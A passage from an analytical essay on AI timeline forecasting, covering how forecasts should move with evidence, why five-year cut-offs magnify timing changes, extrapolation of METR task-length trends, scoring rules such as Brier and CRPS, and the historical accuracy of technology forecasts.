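| 2029 | end of 2034 | 50% | 24% |
| 2030 | end of 2035 | 50% | 13% |
| 2031 | end of 2036 | 50% | 0% |

The forecaster's view of the technology has not changed, but someone who saw only the median dates would count five delays in five years and conclude that the forecaster had been wrong every time. The probabilities for 2031 are a martingale. In the first year, for example, a 12.9% chance of a jump to 100% balances an 87.1% chance of a fall to 43%. The squared changes sum to 0.05 if the milestone has not arrived by 2031 and to 0.79 if it arrives in the fifth year. Their average over all possible outcomes is 0.25, as it should be.

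"Always five years away" can therefore be a consistent forecast, but it can also hide a failure to learn. The table applies only if the forecaster knows the yearly chance. Suppose instead that the chance is either 25% or 5%, and that both seem equally likely at the start. The median wait is again about five years. Five years without the event have a 77% chance at the lower rate but only a 24% chance at the higher one. After five such years, the forecaster should therefore give the higher rate a 23% chance and expect a median wait of about nine more years. A forecaster who still says five has either seen progress that offsets the years without the event or ignored those years, and readers can't tell which from the dates alone.

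How much a year without AGI should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster counts as a trial. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains researcher Tom Davidson's method for estimating the chance of AGI by a given date when there has been none so far. One version treats each calendar year as a trial. Another counts a trial each time the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system grows by 1%. In a year when that amount doubles, the calendar version adds one failure and the computing version adds about 70. Rapid growth also brings future trials closer together, so the computing version can give a higher chance of AGI soon even as failures accumulate.

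### Why the AI record is hard to test

Most AI forecasters publish median dates, which need not be martingales. In the table above, the median can only move later until the milestone arrives. But Augenblick and Rabin also prove a version of their result for expected values, such as a mean arrival date. In that version, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected fall in the forecaster's variance. Without knowing the variance, nobody can call any sequence of expected values unsound, however large its swings, because a sound forecaster who saw a tiny chance of a very extreme outcome could have produced it.

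AI forecasts often have a very large variance. Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder has nearly 41 years between its 50% and 90% dates, so its variance is at least 138 squared years. A three-year change in the mean adds only nine squared years to the total movement, so 15 such changes would still be within the expected total. The test therefore has almost no power against a forecast with such a long tail.

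Probabilities for a fixed date are much easier to judge. Kokotajlo's probability of parity by 2040 rose ten points early on, which looked like a 20-year shift in his median. That rise is a movement of only 0.01, and the expected total by the time the question resolves is 0.21.

Some of the movement in recorded forecasts comes from changes in definitions, conditions, or who is forecasting, rather than changes in belief. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* avoids the problem of changing forecasters by following only people who have made at least two forecasts. Crowd forecasts can also be out of date. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out that users forget to update their old answers, which would make the crowd forecast change more slowly than the views of its active members.

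Carelessness makes a forecast move more. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error in the reported probabilities adds, on average, twice the error's variance to the squared change at each revision. A typical error of five percentage points adds 0.005 per revision, so 50 revisions would add 0.25 even without any news.

Revisions in a predictable direction are stronger evidence of error than large revisions. A large revision may be the right response to big news, and outsiders can seldom judge how big the news was. But if someone's revisions across many questions average out to a rise, even after the rare large falls are counted, that person could have started higher. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, when forecasters updated correctly but started at 60% instead of 50%, a test for drift in one direction detected the error in 52% of samples of 100 forecasts, and a test for excessive movement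 detected it in 6%. When forecasters started correctly but overreacted to news, the movement test detected the error 62% of the time and the drift test 3%.

Any test for drift has to use probabilities rather than log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which analysts often use. Commenters on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* explain that log-odds are generally not martingales. A forecaster at 90% who is equally likely to move to 95% or 85% expects no change in probability, but the average of the two possible log-odds is higher than the starting log-odds, and an analyst could mistake that rise for slow learning.

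AGI forecasts from surveys, forecasting sites and individual researchers all moved to earlier dates after the same few events, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasts would be.

### Signal or reaction to news

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the shift to earlier dates as a real signal because it appears in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The review overstates the case by calling these methods independent, since they have much in common. It also warns that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's calibration against.

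Errors on questions that did resolve give the signal reading better support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, describes forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 of scores on two tests. In 2021, for example, forecasters put most of their probability for the best MATH score in June 2022 between 5% and 20%. The review concludes that forecasts consistently underestimate near-term progress. Forecasters who keep underestimating progress ought to move their dates earlier, and by more than the latest result alone would justify. However, the review's examples were chosen to show surprise, and other evidence is less one-sided. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts moved their dates later for most of the tasks they had also forecast in 2016.

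There is also good evidence that people overreact to news. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers' forecasts of 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, so overreaction was partly a personal habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 1% too much across nearly 300,000 sporting events, after the researchers removed very small trades. Combining many people's views may cancel some of the individual excess, which is a reason to worry more about one forecaster's swings than about a crowd's.

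A well-calibrated forecaster can still overreact. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets all earlier evidence and judges only by the latest signal. Their 70% forecasts can come true 70% of the time, even though their probabilities swing and never settle. Someone forecasting AI who judged each new model without remembering the earlier ones would have the same problem.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they react too strongly to a single model release and too weakly to a change in the underlying trend.

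That pattern fits the AI record fairly well. The long move from mid-century dates to the 2030s or earlier followed several years of strong results, and later revisions have not come close to undoing it. Excess movement like that of the geopolitical forecasters would also be much too small to explain it, since movement 20% too high corresponds to steps only about 10% too large. The move is more likely to reflect real information than noise, and forecasters probably responded to that information late. The smaller swings of 2025 and early 2026, first toward later dates and then toward earlier ones, are harder to tell from noise. Overreaction would produce reversals, but a sound forecast also reverses often, so two or three reversals are only weak evidence of overreaction.

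The November 2026 revision is different. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August forecast gave METR's result less than a 4% chance, so the result is real evidence against the August model, to the extent that METR's rather uncertain estimate can be trusted. A large revision was reasonable, and a small one would have needed special justification.

### What good forecasters do

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 people revised their forecasts on 481 questions in a four-year geopolitical tournament. They measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and used those habits to predict accuracy on the other half. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and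 moved by 11 points.

The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Other things equal, the researchers' model predicts a score of 0.33 for someone who typically changes a forecast by 10 percentage points and 0.39 for someone who typically changes it by 31.

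People who made small updates were more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent updates started no better than others but improved more as a question went on. Small updates therefore seem to be mostly a sign of a good first forecast. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every update 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. About 65% of participants would have done better on their final forecasts with larger updates, and 25% with smaller ones. Telling an AI forecaster to make smaller updates would probably not help.

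The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training. They report in Scientific American that the trained group made smaller, more frequent updates and was more accurate. The training covered base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and how to combine several sources, but did not include general advice to make small updates.

This research and Augenblick and Rabin's used data from the same series of tournaments. Augenblick and Rabin found too much movement in forecasts, while this research found that most people's updates were too small. These results are compatible because the movement test counts every change along the way, while the recalculation scored only each person's final forecast, so a person's forecast can move back and forth too much and still end up short of the right answer.

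The typical question in the tournament lasted 81 days, and evidence usually came in gradually. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold where large shifts are far more common, as in clinical drug trials, where data arrive in a few highly informative steps. AI forecasters get new evidence every week from prices, product releases and benchmark scores, but a measurement like METR's study of Anthropic is rare and can justify moving a forecast by years at once.

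## Why a five-year cut-off magnifies changes in timing

Five years is a popular length for a forecast because it seems too short for the world to change much. Shiller (2026) makes this case in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which estimates how many AI systems with goals, personalities and similar traits will exist by 2050. Companies and governments have little time in five years to change their plans and carry them out, norms shift slowly, and social changes take time to have effects. Shiller therefore thinks a forecaster in 2025 could extend existing trends to 2030 "without too much doubt". He cites the gradual rise in internet use through the 1990s and the ten years smartphones took to saturate their market after the iPhone's launch.

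Shiller also considers the objection that AGI might arrive at any moment and transform everything. He replies that nobody would deploy it everywhere at once, and that it would not immediately remove physical limits such as infrastructure and supply chains. He thinks estimates for 2030 might be reasonably reliable even if AGI came in 2027.

These premises all concern how people and institutions respond to a technology, but AI capability itself can change several times within five years. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR task lengths that rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Task length therefore grew about 1,440-fold in little more than three years. This makes the argument for five-year windows weak for capability milestones,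 though it is much stronger for things like power stations, which companies must plan years ahead.

Adoption is harder to forecast, because extending a trend only works if the forecaster knows how far along it the world will be in five years. Even a perfectly regular trend can give very different values at the five-year mark if it starts two years sooner than expected.

### A three-year change in the median

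Suppose a forecaster's waiting time for a milestone follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This gives a long tail of late dates. If the median wait is m years and the logarithm has a standard deviation of s, the chance of arrival within five years is

P = Φ(ln(5/m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a spread (s) of 0.8 and a median of four years, the forecaster gives an even chance that the wait will be between 2.3 and 6.9 years.

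The table shows how the probability of reaching a milestone within five years changes when the median forecast date moves three years later. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real milestone.

| Change in median wait | Spread of 0.4 | Spread of 0.8 | Spread of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 years | 71% to 20% | 61% to 34% | 57% to 39% |
| 10 to 13 years | 4% to 1% | 19% to 12% | 28% to 21% |
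| 20 to 23 years | below 0.1% both times | 4% to 3% | 12% to 10% |

With a spread of 0.8, the same three-year delay lowers the window probability by 27 percentage points for the nearer forecast and by about one point for the most distant. This is partly because three years is a bigger proportion of four years than of 20. But even if the 20-year median also grew by three quarters, to 35 years, the window probability would fall by only about three points. The nearer forecast is more sensitive because much of its probability lies close to the cut-off, so a small delay moves a lot of it past five years.

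When a forecaster studies a milestone carefully and becomes more confident about its date, their probability distribution for that date narrows. Each later revision to the date then causes a larger change in the probability that the milestone arrives within five years, as long as the date is near the cut-off.

Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to the start of 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026. If his distribution had been lognormal with a spread of 0.8, his chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would have fallen from about 46% to 23%. For someone with the same spread whose median moved from 2050 to 2054, that chance would have fallen only from about 3% to 1.5%. So when two forecasters delay their medians by the same amount, the one whose median was closer to 2030 will seem to have changed their mind about 2030 much more.

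### A two-year change in adoption

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few potential users remain. The logistic curve is the usual formula:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by year t, m is the midpoint, when half of them have adopted, and r is the growth rate. The table compares adoption at year five for a growth rate of 0.8 and for a slower rate at which adoption takes ten years to rise from 10% to 90%, roughly the pace Shiller gives for smartphones.

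| Growth rate per year | Time from 10% to 90% | Midpoint at year 3 | Midpoint at year 5 | Midpoint at year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.5 years | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.44 | 10 years | 71% | 50% | 29% |

A forecaster who knows the exact shape of the faster curve, but is unsure of its timing by two years either way, can't say whether a sixth or five sixths of users will have adopted by year five. Slower adoption reduces this problem, but it makes the forecast safe only when the midpoint is well outside the five-year window. For example, midpoints at years 12 and 14 on the slower curve give 4% and 2% adoption by year five.

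Shiller's reply about AGI therefore depends on how long adoption takes after a capability arrives. If AGI arrived in 2027 and adoption reached its midpoint ten years later, the slower curve would give 4% adoption in 2030, and a forecast that ignored AGI would be nearly right. If adoption reached its midpoint four years after arrival, it would be 39% in 2030.

LEAP's median forecast that AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030 is also sensitive to timing. A curve that passes 17% at a growth rate of 0.8 reaches 50% two years later. AI will probably never assist every work hour, so a real curve would level off below 100%, but a shift in timing would still change the 2030 share by a large factor.

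### What METR task length measures

To forecast the capability itself, forecasters most often extend the trend in METR task length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

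The result measures how difficult a task an AI can do, not how long it can work alone. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A task length of two hours also doesn't mean that an AI can do any two-hour task. METR first measured GPT-5 at two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

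METR has published several growth rates for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that task length at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Over the full series, the new doubling time was 196 days. The new tasks raised the estimated task length for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered it for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models were the same. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

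### From three hours to a work-year

The longest 80% task length that METR had measured by May 2026 was three hours and six minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, so task length must double log₂(2,000/3.1), or about 9.3, times to reach a year of work.

The table multiplies each doubling time by 9.3 and counts from 8 May 2026, when METR added the result. Most of the rates come from 50% task lengths, but METR finds that the 80% trend is very similar.

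| Doubling time | Basis | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Tenfold growth a year | 34 | early 2029 |
| 4 months | Round figure for recent growth | 37 | June 2029 |
| 131 days | Since 2023, new tasks | 40 | September 2029 |
| 165 days | Since 2023, old tasks | 51 | July 2030 |
| 196 days | Full series, new tasks | 60 | May 2031 |
| 7 months | Original paper | 65 | October 2031 |

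A five-year window that opened on 8 May 2026 closes on 8 May 2031. If the doubling time is four months, the milestone arrives nearly two years before the window closes, and if it is seven months, the milestone arrives five months after. With the 196-day doubling time, it arrives about three days after. Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to show whether a date that close to the cut-off falls before or after it, but anyone making a yes-or-no forecast would have to pick one.

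The choice of growth rate matters much less for an easier milestone, such as a month's work, than for a work-year. Reaching a month's work, about 167 hours, takes 5.7 doublings from the same start. That is 23 months at the four-month rate and 40 at the seven-month rate, both well inside the five-year window. METR's original paper forecast that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years.

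Errors in the starting value matter less than errors in the rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. If those times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, task lengths could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the work-year date by about five months if the doubling time is four months, and by about eight if it is seven. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but even a 10% change in a seven-month doubling time moves the date by more than six months. METR's human testers may also have been stronger on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

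Estimates for single models are much noisier. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours. Those ends are 3.7 doublings apart, so a forecast date based on this model alone could shift by up to 15 months at the faster rate, or 26 at the slower, depending on which value in the interval is used.

### Why the extrapolation may fail

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in May 2026. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times that limit, so seven of the 9.3 doublings lie beyond what those tasks could reliably measure. A 2,000-hour task would also have to be one coherent project. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

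Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between two and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

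Part of the growth since 2023 was over that easy stretch. Lee's list gives a task length of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 40 minutes for o1, released in December 2024. A doubling time that includes those years could be too short for later growth. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth after o1. Task length rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. Even at the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 4.8 months.

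The doubling rate could also change. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a trend that began with a seven-month doubling would reach a work-year in about 44 months instead of 65. If each took 10% longer, a trend that began with a four-month doubling would need about 57 months instead of 37. Either change would be hard to detect over the first two or three doublings.

METR's November study of Anthropic is evidence for acceleration at one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the study's finding that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Naam, about five points on Epoch AI's similar index have corresponded to one doubling of 80% task length. If the same relation holds for Anthropic's index,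 growth 1.9 times as fast would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts the opposite, a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for successful attempts) will by then take up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power. Companies can't keep multiplying a share that is already large. A five-year forecast depends heavily on when such a slowdown begins. If the doubling time changed from four months to seven after a year, AI would reach the work-year milestone after 56 months, within the five-year cut-off. If it changed after six months, AI would take 61 months, one month too long.

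Another objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that software scores every task, that no task involves working with other agents and that few penalize mistakes. Naam estimates from Google's and OpenAI's own records that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates based on the METR trend are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

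A gap of that size takes five doublings to close, which is 20 months at the four-month rate or 35 at the seven-month rate. If performance on real work improved as fast as test results, the gap would only delay the milestone. Naam's more serious claim is that performance on real work is improving much more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some evidence against this, at least at lower success rates. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Unless employees had begun giving them easier work, the length of task they could do at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be right, because the length at 80% success may grow more slowly. The agents' success rate also varied with the kind of work, at 79%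 for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% for those that involved writing code to run finished models.

METR has since extended its tests to include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although they had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

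A year-long project involves many judgements of this kind, such as which approach to try and when to abandon it. Even if the trend on tasks that software can check continues, extrapolating from it will probably give too early a date for when AI can complete such a project.

### What a missed deadline does to a score

A fixed date also affects how accurate a forecaster appears. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and it arrives in February 2031. The forecaster gave the correct answer only a 10% chance, so the Brier score is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62, the same as if the milestone had never arrived. If it had arrived two months earlier, the score would have been 0.02, which is nearly perfect.

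The Brier score reasonably counts a near miss as a miss, because a forecaster who says 90% has claimed that even a short delay past the deadline is unlikely. Over many independent questions, near misses and narrow successes should balance out. But AI milestones are seldom independent. If many of them depend on the same trend and it is slightly slower than expected, a forecaster can miss many deadlines by a few months and look badly wrong about the technology.

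Asking for probabilities at several dates helps distinguish a short delay from a complete failure. An optimist might give the milestone a 30% chance by the end of 2028, 60% by 2029, 90% by 2030 and 95% by every later date, while a sceptic gives 10% at every date. The table shows the sum of each forecaster's squared errors across the dates, where lower is better. The squared error at each date is half the Brier score.

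| When the milestone arrives | Optimist, end of 2030 only | Sceptic, end of 2030 only | Optimist, eight dates from 2028 to 2035 | Sceptic, eight dates from 2028 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2030 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 4.88 |
| February 2031 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.27 | 4.08 |
| Not by the end of 2035 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 5.77 | 0.08 |

If the milestone arrives in February 2031, the sceptic looks almost perfect when forecasts are judged at the single deadline, even though the sceptic thought the milestone would probably not arrive by 2035. The optimist does much better than the sceptic when forecasts are judged at the eight dates.

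The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to every possible deadline:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − O(t))² dt

F(t) is the forecast chance that the milestone has arrived by time t, and O(t) is zero before it arrives and one afterwards. If the forecaster is certain of one date, the CRPS is the number of years by which that date is wrong. A delay from the end of December 2030 to the end of February 2031 adds about 0.13 to the optimist's CRPS, but 0.80 to the squared error at the single deadline. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is a proper scoring rule.

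This scoring method needs a full probability distribution over dates, which few forecasters provide. LEAP's quartile dates for AGI and the AI Futures Project's 10%, 50% and 90% dates are a good start, but a scorer must fill in the curve between and beyond those points. The scorer also has to choose an end date, because if an event never happens, the penalty for anyone who expected it grows with every year included. Each year added after 2035 without the milestone would add another 0.9 to the optimist's penalty.

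Forecasts of adoption can use the same score, with the share of users or work hours in place of time. A full distribution for 2030 alone would not solve the timing problem, since a curve that runs two years late can miss by more than 30 percentage points. Forecasts for 2028, 2030 and 2032 would help show whether a forecaster got the growth rate wrong or only the starting date.

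## How accurate short-range technology forecasts have been

Nobody can score forecasts about AI in 2030 yet, but researchers have scored many older forecasts about other technologies. The forecasts most like dated AI milestones are in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Each one named a year for a technological event, and it succeeded if the timing was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's range (the time between the forecast and the named year). An event forecast for five years ahead had to happen between three and a half and six and a half years later, while one forecast for ten years ahead could be three years early or late.

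Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% to 39% of forecasts succeeded at ranges of one to five years and of six to ten years, but only 14% at longer ranges. Ten-year forecasts were still less precise than five-year ones, because the error allowed for a successful forecast grows with the range. If the success rate stays the same while this margin doubles, the typical error in years roughly doubles too.

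The success rate can also be used to estimate the spread of the lognormal curves in the previous section. If the forecast year is the median and the event always happens eventually, a spread of about 0.6 gives a 39% chance of falling within the margin. A milestone forecast for five years ahead would then have a 50% chance of arriving in 3.3 to 7.5 years and a 10% chance of taking longer than 10.8 years. Forecasts of events that never happened must also count as failures, so the true pattern is probably a tighter spread plus some chance that the event never happens.

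Fye and colleagues found that, of nine forecast attributes, only the forecasting method and time range had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods did best overall, but expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Experts therefore seem to be best at judging whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at judging when. Errors were as likely to be early as late, which counts against the common belief that technology arrives later than people expect.

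Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a follow-up by Mullins (2018), which aimed to evaluate at least 400 forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some odd results. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The description was correct, but it had been true since 1972, so Mullins recorded an error of 13 years. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women who would have jobs in 1990 at 55.2%. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but employment had reached 55% in 1985, and a five-year error was outside the 30% margin. Some forecasts had no arrival date, such as one that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and Mullins gave many of these an error of zero years.

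Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's results. Mullins based the study on Fye and colleagues' design, so their 38% should also be treated as a rough figure.

### Forecasts that only had to come true by a deadline

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) lists 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate the forecasts and found that fewer than half were good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but no more than 50% were correct in any other field.

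In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to home receivers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The experts differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had occurred.

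Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims on their list. Muehlhauser checks this against their second list, of "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds of at most five to one, or a probability of 5/6 (83%). If every item on the main list was more likely than that, they expected more than 83 of the 100 to come true and were badly overconfident.

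Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of these forecasts on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

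The scoring rule probably explains much of the gap between 76% here and 14% in the older study. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested and qualified system, a company offered one for sale or a military was using one experimentally. The technology could have arrived at any time before the deadline. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would fail if the technology arrived before late 2012.

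Other choices made it harder for the forecasters to score well. Kott and Perconti removed caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a plain claim that the technology would exist. Their list also includes forecasts from different authors that cannot both be right, such as one that combat aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and one that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons.

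The study's largest omission is technologies that nobody predicted. Someone who correctly forecast ten minor weapons but missed the most important new one would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this as a profound limitation and say that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as predicting one that never appears.

### Evidence at about five years

Few studies examine five-year forecasts separately. The Horizon Reports, an annual series on technology in education, placed some technologies in a "four to five years" band for adoption. According to Tec de Monterrey's *The Horizon Report looks back for the first time*, the series first re-examined its earlier forecasts in its 16th edition, in a section called "Fail or Scale". By then, the first edition's five-year forecasts had come due about ten years earlier. The reports show what educators expected, but we can't tell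 how often they were right without a count of every technology placed in the band and a fixed rule for when schools or universities had adopted it.

The TechCast forecasting project gives some evidence on adoption, though from forecasts made ten years ahead. It predicts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialized countries. Kott and Perconti report an average error of "+3/-1 years", but TechCast apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when adoption had reached that level.

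The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts on politics and economics, some of them for three to five years ahead. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Open Philanthropy gives the scores behind that remark. The table converts them into two measures: the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened, and the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts predicted.

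| Forecasters | Range | Typical gap | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts | 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts | Mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Experts' accuracy declined only modestly at longer range, and Open Philanthropy notes that the drop is smaller than the phrase suggests. The forecasts predicted little of the variation even at one or two years, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Many of the questions also had no steady trend to follow, such as which party would win a majority or whether growth would speed up. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well people can forecast the cost of a technology that has improved for decades.

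Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, mostly asked questions lasting one to six months. On one measure, ordinary forecasters were about as accurate as chance a little over a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did when the closing date was eight months nearer. This suggests that the best forecasters' accuracy fades slowly, but forecasts made about a year ahead can't show whether it lasts over five years.

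### How a trend model states its own error

A statistical model can use past errors to estimate how wrong its next forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for technology costs. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year moves all later costs off the old trend line. If the shocks are independent, then

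expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is measured in logarithms. K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes used to make the forecast, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend from limited data. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, the main risk is that the forecaster has the wrong trend.

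The expected squared error of a five-year forecast is 20K² with five years of past changes and 7.6K² with 16 years. The typical error is the square root of this, so the longer record cuts it from about 4.5K to 2.8K, or by a little more than a third.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on historical data. For each possible date in the past, they forecast later costs from the six most recent years of data. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with range much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if shocks were independent from year to year. They corrected for this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. At longer ranges, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

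Their main example is the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year. The table applies their corrected formula to forecasts of several lengths, using 33 years of past price changes. Prices are shown as shares of the 2013 price.

| Years ahead | Median price | Range with a 95% chance | Chance of a higher price than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 67% to 122% | 26% |
| 5 | 61% | 24% to 153% | 14% |
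| 10 | 37% | 9% to 153% | 8% |
| 17 | 18% | 2% to 138% | 5% |

Price forecasts become less precise as they look further ahead, but a fall in price becomes more likely because the trend adds the same amount every year while random shocks partly cancel out. Under the model, a technology with a long record of falling prices has a one-in-seven chance of costing more in five years than it does now.

Farmer and Lafond's test favours trend forecasting because of how they chose the technologies. They started with 66 and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. The results therefore describe forecast errors only for the 53 technologies that did improve.

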